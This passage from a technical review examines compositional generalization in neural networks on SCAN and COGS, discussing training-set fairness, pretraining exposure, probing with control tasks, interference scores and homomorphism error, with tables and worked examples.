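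They illustrate this with eight small formulas in logic. T and F stand for true and false, ¬ reverses a value, ε leaves it unchanged, and ⇒ means "if … then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second false. The training set is T ⇒ εF, T ⇒ ¬F, F ⇒ ¬T and F ⇒ εT. The test includes T ⇒ ¬T, which is new, but the learner has seen ¬T give F in the third formula and T ⇒ F come out false in the first, so it can look up both steps. The training set is fair even though it contains only half the formulas.

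A fair test gives a network the information it needs during training, so missing information can't explain a failure. Geiger and colleagues built such a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 500,000 training examples, and also trained the networks on the intermediate steps. Four standard networks got 47 to 54 percent of the test items right, though one of them, an LSTM, had learned 98 percent of its training examples. Two networks whose design followed the task's tree structure reached 80 and 90 percent. Doubling the size of the networks' representations made practically no difference, and Geiger and colleagues attribute the standard networks' failure to their architecture.

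The COGS test of subjects with a modifier is unfair by this definition. Wu and colleagues add that languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner could reasonably conclude that modifiers occur only in objects. Jabbar and colleagues (2025) go further and call the case ill-posed. They show that it becomes easier when some test examples are moved into the training data, and that lexical cases become harder when the test word behaves less like others of its class. They also report that pretrained language models, whose pretraining data included the structure, handle it without difficulty.

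Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that some cases are harder than others. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues define a property *sufficient* for fairness but describe it as a minimal requirement. A training set can lack a sufficient property and still support the right generalization. For their own view, Moisio and colleagues argue that people understand familiar structures in new places. For example, a reader can follow a sentence with a very long and unusual subject even if she has never encountered a subject with that exact structure.

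People have heard a great deal of language, though, while the original COGS contains only three kinds of noun phrase. The comparison with people shows that structural generalization is possible, but not that COGS provides enough evidence for it. The series of COGS experiments is better evidence that a network can generalize without fairness in Geiger and colleagues' sense. Even the most varied training set has no subject with a prepositional phrase, so the baseline learner would still fail, but the Transformers scored 92.4 percent.

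To apply the definition, we must also decide what counts as the same input. If each action is a separate input, SCAN's "jump" test is unfair as well, because "twice" never applies to JUMP in training. Moisio and colleagues read the standard as allowing a new word if its logical form has the same shape as a familiar word's. On that reading, lexical cases are fair and structural ones aren't, but the standard then assumes that the learner already groups words by the shape of their logical forms, which is part of what a network has to learn.

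The original data's support for the intended answer may be best treated as a matter of degree. When prepositional phrases are the only modifiers and all of them occur in objects, a rule restricting them to objects fits the data well. When adjectives, participial phrases and relative clauses all occur in both subjects and objects, that restriction on prepositional phrases becomes less plausible, although no training example contradicts it.

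### What pretrained models have already seen

All of these measures require knowing what the model was trained on, and for a pretrained model the benchmark's training set is only a small part of that. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that a model such as T5 has almost certainly been trained on sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, which COGS withholds from its training set.

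They replaced such words in two ways and fine-tuned T5 again. In one version, they used strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining data. In the other, they added new tokens to the vocabulary, each with a new *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input. They also tested the replaced words in new sentences, but in positions where those words had appeared during fine-tuning. The table shows percentage accuracy on the lexical cases only.

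| Words in COGS | New positions | Familiar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Unseen strings (four versions) | 74.0–79.8 | 69.9–78.3 |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New tokens, average of existing embeddings | 7.0 | 37.9 |

On the full generalization set, accuracy fell from 83 percent to between 64 and 69 percent with the strings, and to 32 percent or less with the new tokens. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier results had substantially overestimated T5's ability to generalize.

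T5 did at least as well with the string "bahufowu" in new positions as in familiar ones, so the drop in accuracy with the strings may reflect difficulty with strange words in general rather than a failure to generalize. The new tokens do show a real problem with generalization, since accuracy with random embeddings was more than 40 points lower in new positions than in familiar ones. An inability to write the tokens does not explain this gap, because about 97 percent of outputs in the lexical cases contained at least one of them.

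But the new tokens may also put a pretrained model at a disadvantage. A small T5 without pretraining scored 74.9 percent on the full set with random embeddings, while the same design after full pretraining scored 27.9. Pretraining may have adapted the network to embeddings unlike the new ones. As pretraining increased, accuracy fell to 51.6 percent with 50 million tokens of text, rose to 78.7 with 100 million, and then fell again. The low scores with new tokens are therefore better read as a lower bound than as a corrected measurement.

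Sun and colleagues confirmed that replacing words sharply lowers the scores of pretrained models but not those of networks trained from scratch, which have no earlier knowledge of words such as "hedgehog". Comparing the two kinds of model on the original words can therefore make the pretrained one look better at recombination than it is.

However, prior exposure to the test words cannot explain all the benefits of pretraining. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining on languages other than English, or even on computer code, improved results on SCAN and COGS compared with training from scratch. Code contains some English words, but it is unlikely to show how English sentences use "hedgehog". Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse, so the pretraining data must have something in common with the task.

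Researchers who cannot inspect the pretraining data sometimes use indirect checks. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that pretrained models may already have seen the withheld combinations, and compares the models' results on random and compositional splits. The models did much better on the random splits, so the withheld combinations were still difficult even if the models had seen some of them. This comparison can't show how much exposure the models had, or how much lower their scores would have been without it.

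### What more varied data changes in the network

The experiments with small networks identify causes in the training data, because the researchers changed the data and kept the architecture and the test the same. They provide much less evidence about what the trained networks do differently. Patel and colleagues found that as the number of verbs increased, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. If the embeddings are similar, the rest of the network is more likely to treat the words alike. But the extra verbs may have changed other parts of the network too, and Patel and colleagues did not test whether moving the embedding alone would improve accuracy.

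Patel and colleagues came closer to locating the change by training a Transformer in two stages, first on 50 verbs with 200 commands each and then on the original SCAN data. The model generalized very poorly to "jump" when all its weights could change in the second stage, but scored almost perfectly when they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the embeddings and output layer. The network had therefore learned enough from the 50 verbs to handle "jump", and further training of all its weights on the narrow data destroyed that ability.

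T5 and BART were pretrained on text containing many kinds of English noun phrase, yet after fine-tuning on COGS they score 0 on subjects with a modifier. Fine-tuning on so few structures may undo a useful grouping of phrases that the models learned in pretraining. Alternatively, they may never have learned in pretraining to connect such phrases with logical forms.

The frozen layers could contain a general operation for "twice" that applies to any verb, or a narrower one that works only for embeddings close to those of the 50 training verbs. Either would give the right answer for "jump twice" once the embedding of "jump" had moved close enough to those of the training verbs.

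## Reading hidden states: similarity, probes and interference

Hidden states give more direct evidence than outputs about what a network computes, and Lake and Baroni already examined them in the original SCAN paper. They took the design that did best across all their experiments, trained it on the "jump" split, and chose the run with the median accuracy. This network has no attention, so the decoder learns about the command only through the encoder's final hidden state. Lake and Baroni compared these final states using *cosine similarity*:

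cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the states point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For several commands, the researchers listed the training commands with the most similar states.

| Command | Most similar training commands |
|---|---|
| run | look (0.73), walk (0.65), walk after run (0.55) |
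| jump | run (0.15), walk (0.13), turn right (0.12) |
| run twice | look twice (0.72), run twice and look opposite right thrice (0.65) |
| jump twice | walk and walk (0.19), run and walk (0.16) |

The hidden state for "run" was close to those for the other verbs, but the one for "jump" was not close to any other. In the network trained on a random split, where "jump" occurred in many composed commands, its neighbours resembled those of "run". The isolation of "jump" therefore comes from the training data.

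This best fits one of the four faults described earlier, a failure to encode "jump" as an action word, which is also Lake and Baroni's explanation. Under the other three faults, the state for "jump" should resemble those of other verbs. But a low cosine does not rule out a shared marker for verbs. Suppose two states of length 1 share one component of size s and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine is s², so a cosine of 0.15 allows a shared component of 0.39, which a decoder could easily detect.

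The isolation could also come from the output side. The final state has to make the decoder produce JUMP, so it may be unusual even if the problem is the untrained output position described earlier. The cosines are correlational, so they can't show which of the two faults causes the errors.

### How a probe works

Cosine similarity compares whole states. A *probe* is a small model that looks for one particular property in them. To find out whether a SCAN network records how often to repeat an action, a researcher would take these steps:

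1. Run the trained network on many commands, without changing its weights, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position.
2. Label each state with the correct number of repetitions: one, two or three.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the state alone. A *linear* probe gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and converts the scores into probabilities: p = softmax(Ah + b), where h is the state and A and b are the probe's own weights.
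4. Test the probe on states from commands that were not in its training data.

If the probe does much better than chance, the states contain information about the property. This doesn't show that the network computed the property, because the probe may have learned to compute it from other information in the states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a state preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

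Their solution is a *control task*. They probed ELMo, a pretrained language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

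| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorize almost anything, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

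*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that the probe alone learns the random labels. The paper's method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.5 percent on a control task. This made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a given hidden state will lead a model to the right answer. Insertion works more often with states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26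 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Probing studies on SCAN would need these controls too. Commands with "twice" are longer than those without it, so a probe for repetition might be detecting length. The vocabulary has only 13 words, so a probe can easily memorize a label for each, which makes it hard to tell whether a network encodes the category "verb" or just four separate words.

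### Information that a network does not need

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In their training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the trained networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present.

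For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate, where chance is 50 percent. With the same amount of ordinary training data, in mixed tenses, accuracy was 82.9 percent. Results for the grammatical number of subjects and objects were similar. The probes could not have succeeded by memorizing words, because the words that carried the property in each probe's test set did not occur in its training set.

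Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. In a related experiment on the full training data, replacing these with random embeddings lowered the tense probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, which is still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues found in artificial tasks that networks can encode a property even when it varies at random with respect to the task.

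The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. That is a reasonable standard for encoding, but explaining why a network fails also requires evidence about whether and how it uses the property. It would not be surprising if a probe detected "twice" in the hidden state for "jump twice", since the network has just read the word.

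### The right variables and the wrong answer

The earlier example of a Transformer that did not use the variables it had encoded comes from Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*. They generated tasks by mixing six modules, θ_1 to θ_6, each a fixed table of weights. A list of six numbers, z, determines how much of each module goes into a task:

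W = Σ_m z_m θ_m

y = a · σ(Wx)

Here x is an input, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, a is a fixed list of weights and y is the correct output. A Transformer received several examples of x and y from one task, then had to predict y for a new x without ever receiving z. Each task combined two modules. The researchers trained the Transformer on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of modules and tested it on the other three.

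The Transformer predicted y fairly well on the training pairs and failed on the new ones. But a linear probe trained only on hidden states from the training pairs could also recover z from the hidden states for the new pairs, so the Transformer must have encoded z in much the same way for both.

Kobayashi and colleagues then changed the architecture so that the Transformer had to pass a short code to a second component, which used it to build a small network that predicts y. The whole system still learned only from the correct outputs, without access to the true z. This version generalized to the new pairs. The researchers also showed by construction that a simplified Transformer could carry out the second step itself, so the ordinary network's failure isn't due to a basic limit of the architecture.

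Two further experiments suggest that the ordinary Transformer fitted each task from its examples without relying on the modules. On tasks with random weights in place of the modules, it had modest success, while the modified version failed completely. When the researchers divided the modules into two groups that never mixed in training, the modified version generalized much worse, but the ordinary one did no worse than before. If the ordinary Transformer did not rely on the modules, z may be readable only as a by-product, like tense in the networks of Ravichander and colleagues.

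Forcing a network to produce the right variables does not reliably improve generalization. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) reports that networks with a similar bottleneck extracted the correct variables, but later processing did not use them well, and out-of-distribution performance was generally no better. Kobayashi and colleagues' second component had the same form as the process that generated the data, which probably made the variables much easier to use.

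### Separate factors that later layers mix

Information can also be present at one layer and degrade before the output. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a given position in an image. The networks received the horizontal position x and the vertical position y through separate input units, so the two were fully separated from the start. Training included every value of x and every value of y but no spots in the central region.

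When given coordinates in that region, the networks drew several spots instead of one. Their output was close to the sum of two averages, one of the training images with the right x and one of those with the right y. The networks had blended memorized images, even though the input specified x and y separately.

To follow this through the layers, Liang and colleagues measured how a layer's state changes when x or y shifts slightly. Let g_xx and g_yy be the squared sizes of the two changes and g_xy their dot product. The factorization score is

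1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

The score is 1 if the two changes are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are identical or exactly opposite. It fell gradually from layer to layer, as did linear probes' accuracy in recovering x and y.

Liang and colleagues prevented the failure by adding images of vertical and horizontal stripes, which show one coordinate at a time, to the training data. With stripes and a small number of spots, the networks drew correct spots in a region left out of training. This supports the diagnosis, but the stripes also gave the networks direct practice at drawing each coordinate. The task is very simple, and the researchers leave open whether the same thing happens in Transformers or language models.

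### Readable parts that do not add up

The parts may even remain readable in a network's last layer without combining in a regular way. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image-recognition networks to name two attributes of an object, such as colour and shape. They varied the share of possible combinations that appeared in the training data and measured the final hidden states in two ways.

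The first measurement was the accuracy of linear probes trained on examples of all combinations, including those the network had never seen. The second was additivity. The state for a red square is additive if it equals a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". The measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − (u_1 + u_2)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

where f(x) is the state for image x, u_1 and u_2 are the vectors for its two attributes, and f̄ is the average state. A value of 1 means that the two vectors predict every state exactly.

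| Combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Additivity | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Weak | Chance level |
| 25–75% | 100% | Emerging | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the probe is perfect while the network makes many mistakes. The probe does better because it was trained on the new combinations and can fit its boundaries to them, while the network's output layer learned only from the training combinations. If the state for a blue circle lies somewhere unexpected, that layer may misclassify it, even though some other boundary would classify it correctly.

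Additive states remove this difficulty, because the familiar combinations determine where the new one must lie:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

Uselis and colleagues prove that if hidden states are exactly additive and the attribute vectors are sufficiently independent, two training combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. Their networks needed far more combinations because they first had to learn an additive code from the data. Additivity and accuracy both rose with the variety of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that additivity caused the improvement in accuracy.

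A probe's training data therefore matters a great deal. Uselis and colleagues' probe shows that some boundary separates the attributes once all combinations are known. Kobayashi and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the probe had to work on combinations missing from its own training, and their Transformer still gave wrong answers.

### When readability and generalization rise together

In other experiments, modules can be decoded from the hidden states of networks that generalize. Redhardt, Akram and Schug, three of Kobayashi's co-authors, trained simple feedforward networks on a similar family of modular tasks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), they found that larger networks trained on more tasks generalized to new combinations of modules, provided the training tasks covered the modules well. When networks generalized, linear probes could recover which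 modules a task used.

This was true even in one condition where the networks had to infer the task from examples. A linear probe on the input did worse than guessing the average (R² of −0.23), but a probe on the third layer reached 0.90, and the networks' own R² on new combinations was 0.97. Across networks of different sizes, probe performance accounted for 84 to 93 percent of the variation in generalization, depending on how the input presented the task.

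The most informative networks received the module weights directly as input. A probe on the input is therefore bound to succeed, but in networks that failed to generalize, the information was missing from deeper layers. Like Liang and colleagues, Redhardt and colleagues conclude that receiving separate parts is not enough for a network to generalize.

They also suggest that successful generalization depends on a linear representation of the parts. Their correlations are consistent with this, but network size and the variety of training tasks could improve both readability and accuracy without one causing the other. The Transformer in the 2024 experiment shows that readable parts are not sufficient for generalization, though they may be necessary for it or may simply accompany it.

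The researchers found a weaker relationship in four image generators, which had to draw scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes. Probe performance accounted for 49 to 76 percent of the variation in success across types of prompt. The same types of prompt tended to be hard for all four generators, so part of this correlation may come from properties of the prompts, such as how many objects they contain.

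### The interference score

Most of these studies measure hidden states and accuracy across whole networks or tasks, whereas *Adversarial Concept Search* tries to predict which individual commands a network will get wrong. It starts from *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than its states have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In theory, a network can still recover the features exactly if only a few are active at once. With noise, recovery is less reliable when active features have similar directions.

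For SCAN, the researchers estimated a direction a_i for each word by averaging the hidden states at that word across the training commands that contain it. The *interference score* of a command with the set of words S is

CI = max_i (1/|S|) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

where i and j range over S, and repeated words count once. Suppose the cosines for "jump around left" are 0.1 between "jump" and "around", 0.2 between "jump" and "left", and 0.6 between "around" and "left". The sums are 0.3 for "jump", 0.7 for "around" and 0.8 for "left". The largest, divided by the number of words, gives a score of 0.27. Nobody has to run the network on the command to calculate this, although the researchers did use a tenth of the held-out commands to choose which layer to measure.

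One study trained small Transformers with states of 8 to 64 numbers on between 4 and 80 percent of SCAN's commands. With little training data, the words clustered by role, with actions in one group and modifiers in another. With more data, they spread out more evenly. The largest networks correctly handled 79 percent of new commands after training on 4 percent of SCAN, and 99.9 percent after training on 80 percent.

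To evaluate the score, the researchers ranked commands from most to least interference and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is roughly the share of top-ranked commands that failed, averaged over each position in the list where a failure occurs. For a random ranking, it equals the overall failure rate.

| Numbers per state | Share of SCAN in training | Failure rate | Area for the interference ranking |
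|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| 64 | 4% | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.234 | 0.257 |

The ranking was better than chance in all 11 settings where the researchers could estimate it reliably, though the margin ranged from slight to wide. The score only weakly predicts whether a single answer is correct. Its strongest correlation with correctness was −0.28, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation.

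The score still contains information that simple statistics of the data do not. It correlated with correctness more strongly than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings, and the correlation generally held among commands of the same length. It was weaker for two-word commands, where the researchers noticed errors such as three jumps for "jump twice". They attribute many of these errors to confusion between modifiers.

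They also trained networks on identical data with different random seeds and compared 75 of them. If the score captures something specific to a network, the network's own ranking should predict its failures better than the other networks' rankings do. The advantage was small. On average, a network's own ranking beat about 55 percent of the others. Most of what the score predicts therefore seems to be common to networks trained on the same data.

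These tests used random samples of SCAN, which require much less recombination than the "jump" split. On that split, the interference score might even make hard commands look easy. In Lake and Baroni's network, "jump" had low cosines with everything, and if the word averages in a Transformer behaved similarly, commands with "jump" would get low interference scores. Low similarity can be a good or bad sign depending on which words are compared, because similarity between "jump" and "run" can help a network treat them alike, whereas similarity between "jump" and "twice" can make it harder to keep them apart in one command.

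The method also depends on how researchers prepare the hidden states. When testing it on language models answering two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, the researchers first subtracted the average state of each broad group of questions. Higher interference then went with more errors in Llama-3.2-3B (a correlation with correctness of −0.21). Without the subtraction, the correlation was +0.18. The researchers explain that the groups differ in both typical interference score and difficulty, which hides the pattern within each group. That justifies the subtraction, but anyone applying the method to a new task would first have to identify the right groups.

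### What a measurement adds to accuracy

Measuring hidden states adds little if accuracy already guarantees the result. Redhardt and colleagues prove that high accuracy does guarantee, in one sense, that a task's parts can be read from the network. Suppose a network answers more than 99 percent of inputs correctly across all tasks, and any two tasks agree on less than 80 percent of inputs. Then at least 90 percent of the tasks must have an error rate of at most 10 percent. Each of these tasks can be identified by comparing the network's answers with those each task requires, because no other task could match 90 percent of them. The proof does not guarantee that a *linear* probe will succeed or that a particular hidden layer will contain the information, so either finding would add information beyond accuracy.

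Measurements are more useful when they distinguish between explanations that predict the same score. Kobayashi and colleagues' Transformer could have failed because it did not identify the new tasks or because it could not carry them out. The probe pointed to the second explanation, and the researchers used that result to design a successful repair. An interference score can still help a developer choose which combinations to test first, even if it doesn't explain the errors.

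A probe could provide more information about "jump twice" than the cosines. A researcher could train it to distinguish "twice" from "thrice" in the encoder's final states for commands with "walk", "run" and "look", then apply it unchanged to "jump twice" and "jump thrice". If it failed, the network would not be recording the repetition for "jump" in the way it does for other verbs. If it succeeded, the fault would more likely be that the decoder stops too early or cannot produce JUMP in a new position. To test whether the decoder relies on the information the probe detects, the researcher would have to change the state and see whether the output changes with it.

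## Homomorphism error: a measure of whether hidden states combine by rule

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*, try to measure composition itself, whereas a probe tests a hidden state for one chosen property. If a network has a general rule for "twice", the same rule should take its state for "walk" to its state for "walk twice" and its state for "look" to its state for "look twice". *Homomorphism error* measures how far the network departs from such a rule. The name refers to the definition of compositional meaning as a homomorphism, which An and Du apply to hidden states.

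They propose homomorphism error as a way to find out why models fail, which they think behavioural tests do little to explain. A longer version of the paper adds an experiment in which they trained networks to keep the error low.

### Calculating the error

An and Du write Φ(e) for the hidden state of an expression e at a given layer. If the expression has several tokens, they average the tokens' states. For each modifier m, they train an *operator* ⋆_m to predict the state of the modified expression, m(e), from the state of the original one. The modifier error is the average squared distance between the predicted and actual states:

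HE_mod = E ‖⋆_m(Φ(e)) − Φ(m(e))‖²

Here E is the average over examples, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. If m is "twice" and e is "walk", the operator receives the state for "walk" and has to predict the state for "walk twice".

The sequence error does the same for a connector c, such as "then", whose operator receives the states of the two expressions it joins:

HE_seq = E ‖⋆_c(Φ(e1), Φ(e2)) − Φ(e1 c e2)‖²

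An error of 0 means the operator predicts every combined state exactly. An and Du train a linear operator, a bilinear one (which multiplies numbers from one input by numbers from another) and a small neural network, then average the three errors.

Suppose each of a network's states consists of two numbers, and the operator for "twice" can multiply the verb's state by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. The combined state is the average of the verb's state and the state for "twice".

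| Command | State for the verb | State for "twice" | Combined state | Best prediction from the verb | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk twice | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| look twice | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | 1 |
| jump twice | (2, 0) | (2, 8) | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | 4 |

Adding "twice" changes the second number from 0 to 1 for "walk" and "look", but from 0 to 4 for "jump". The operator has to use one formula for all three verbs, and the best formula keeps the first number and always predicts 2 for the second. The modifier error is the average of the squared errors, 1, 1 and 4, which is 2. Without "jump", the error would be 0.

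### An earlier measure

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, had already introduced a similar measure, *tree reconstruction error*. The researcher supplies the structure of each input and a rule for combining two vectors, such as addition. A program then looks for the vectors for the primitives that let this rule reproduce the network's own representations as closely as possible:

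TRE = (1/n) Σ_i δ(f(x_i), f̂(d_i))

Here f(x_i) is the network's representation of input x_i, f̂(d_i) is the representation the rule builds from the input's structure d_i, and δ measures distance. If the rule is addition, a low error means the representations are nearly additive in the sense described in the last section. Andreas chooses the form of the rule and searches for representations of the parts. An and Du instead take the parts' states from the network and search for the rule.

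Andreas shows that researchers must restrict the rule in advance. If every input has its own structure, some rule always gives an error of zero, because it can list the right result for each pair of parts. In the example above, a flexible enough operator could learn that (2, 0) is an exception and predict all three combined states exactly. An operator that predicts its training examples well may therefore have memorized them. Accurate predictions for a verb it was not trained on would be much better evidence of a rule.

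Andreas also tested whether lower error correlates with better generalization. A "speaker" network received descriptions of two objects, each with two attributes, and sent a short string of characters to a "listener" network, which had to reconstruct the objects. Training left out a third of the possible pairs of objects. Across 100 pairs of networks, those with lower error had a smaller gap between training and test results (r = 0.50), but they also did worse overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward). Many low-error codes were trivial, such as sending the same message every time, which is perfectly predictable but gives the listener no information about the objects.

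Good generalization did not require low error either. Two of the codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96, yet their listeners earned almost the same reward on new pairs, 0.61 and 0.59.

### What happened in An and Du's networks

An and Du trained small decoder-only Transformers from scratch on a language similar to SCAN, with primitives such as "walk" and "jump", modifiers such as "twice" and connectors such as "then". Each hidden state had 128 numbers. They trained every configuration with five random seeds and tested it on 200 commands for each number of primitives from 5 to 12.

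The experiments varied the number of layers, the number of primitives in the training commands, and the amount of noise. The noise consisted of meaningless words such as "foo", inserted at random positions in the training commands without changing the outputs. The test commands contained no noise.

| Condition | Accuracy on longer commands (%) | Modifier error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 layers | about 40–60, little effect of depth | differences of about 0.001, no clear trend |
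| Training commands with one primitive | 35–47 | 0.015–0.018 |
| Training commands with up to two, three or four primitives | 40–60 | 0.005–0.007 |
| No noise words | about 47 | about 0.002 |
| 15 noise words | about 42 | about 0.012 |

Depth made little difference to either accuracy or error. Going from one primitive to two helped, but going beyond two added little. With more noise, accuracy fell and modifier error rose, while sequence error stayed fairly stable. An and Du conclude that modifiers are especially vulnerable to spurious patterns in the data.

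They attribute the threshold to the absence of connectors, since a command with one primitive has nothing to join. This accounts for the lower accuracy, but not for the higher *modifier* error, because "jump twice" can still occur in that training set. A developer who relied on the error would look for a problem with "twice", when the word missing from training was "then". The training sets also differ in variety, since four verbs, two modifiers and one connector allow only 12 commands with one primitive, but 156 with one or two.

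The coverage and noise experiments share one setting, with four layers, up to two primitives and no noise. In that setting, the modifier error is 0.005 to 0.007 in one experiment and about 0.002 in the other. The two figures may summarize the layers differently, but the gap is a third to a half of the whole effect of noise.

### What the correlation supports

An and Du's main evidence that homomorphism error predicts generalization comes from the noise experiment. They averaged error and accuracy at each noise level and fitted a quadratic and a cubic curve to the averages, and both gave an R² of 0.73. If the plot contains all 16 levels from 0 to 15, the same curves fitted to unrelated numbers would give an average R² of only 0.13 and 0.20, so the curves' flexibility is unlikely to explain the relationship.

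But accuracy differs by only about five percentage points across the whole range, and averaging removes the variation among networks trained with the same amount of noise. The result therefore doesn't show that homomorphism error explains 73 percent of why one network generalizes better than another. Adding noise changes both homomorphism error and accuracy, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Accuracy fell steadily as An and Du added noise, so the number of noise words would also predict accuracy well, without any need to examine hidden states.

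To show that homomorphism error adds information beyond the noise level, one would have to compare networks at the same noise level and check whether those with lower error are more accurate. The interference score from the last section had only a small advantage in such a comparison.

*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* reports a stronger correlation for a related measure. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi change one part of an input and measure how consistently the network's internal states change. The measure's correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.94 across four kinds of Transformer on SCAN and COGS. They also prove that a high score on the training data limits how much worse a network can do on new combinations. This evidence is more varied than An and Du's, but differences between architectures and between datasets could still produce much of the correlation.

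Another problem is that test commands in the noise experiment were much longer than training commands, with at least five primitives rather than at most two. If each primitive takes at most one modifier, no training output is longer than six actions, while a test output can have 36. Networks can fail on long outputs because they stop too early or reach positions they have not trained on, and neither form of homomorphism error measures those faults. Accuracy fell without much change in sequence error, even though each test command contains at least four connectors, so something that neither error measures may have caused the drop. Withholding "jump twice" from training while keeping test commands as short as the training commands would test combination separately from length.

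It is unclear whether the fall from 47 to 42 percent is in whole outputs or individual tokens. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports both exact-match accuracy and *mean token accuracy*, which gives credit for each correct token. An and Du describe their score as the average percentage of correctly predicted output sequences, which suggests exact match. But networks trained only on single primitives scored 35 to 47 percent on commands that join at least five of them with a word the networks had never encountered, and it is hard to believe that they got so many outputs completely right. The scores would be much less surprising as token accuracy, since guessing among four actions gets a quarter of the tokens right. In that case, the five-point drop might not reflect any change in how many commands the networks could carry out.

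### What the definition measures

In the longer version, An and Du define the combined state of a modified expression as

h_m(e) = ½(h_e + h_m)

where h_e is the state of the original expression and h_m the state of the modifier. This definition largely determines what the modifier error can show.

If the operator receives both h_e and h_m, it can average them, and the error is then exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. For "jump twice" in the example, the average of (2, 0) and (2, 8) is (2, 4), which is the combined state. The same operator would also give zero error on an untrained network with random weights.

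If the operator receives only h_e, it can still get that half of the sum right. The best it can do for the other half is to use ĥ_m, its best prediction of the modifier's state from h_e. The ideal output is ½h_e + ½ĥ_m, and subtracting the true combined state from this leaves ½(ĥ_m − h_m). Squaring and averaging gives

HE_mod = ¼ E ‖h_m − ĥ_m‖²

The error is therefore a quarter of the *unexplained variance* of the modifier's state, the part that the operator cannot predict from the expression being modified. In the example, the second numbers in the states for "twice" are 2, 2 and 8. The best prediction is 4, so the squared errors are 4, 4 and 16, which average 8. A quarter of that is 2, the same value as before.

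An and Du's paper contains both versions. The operator takes only Φ(e) in the description of the measurement, but it takes both states in the formula for the training experiment. They also use a bilinear operator, which normally needs two inputs, so the measurement may use both states too. If the second input is the state of "twice" on its own, it is the same every time and adds no information, so the quarter formula still applies. If it is the state of "twice" within the command, a perfect operator would have no error, and the reported values would come from imperfect operators. A purely bilinear operator, for example, cannot in general reproduce the average, because doubling h_e doubles the operator's output but adds only ½h_e to the average.

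The version of the modifier error that receives only the part measures how regularly the network's state at "twice" depends on its state at the verb. In a decoder-only Transformer, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state for "walk" is the same whether or not "twice" follows. The network can therefore combine the two words only at "twice" or later.

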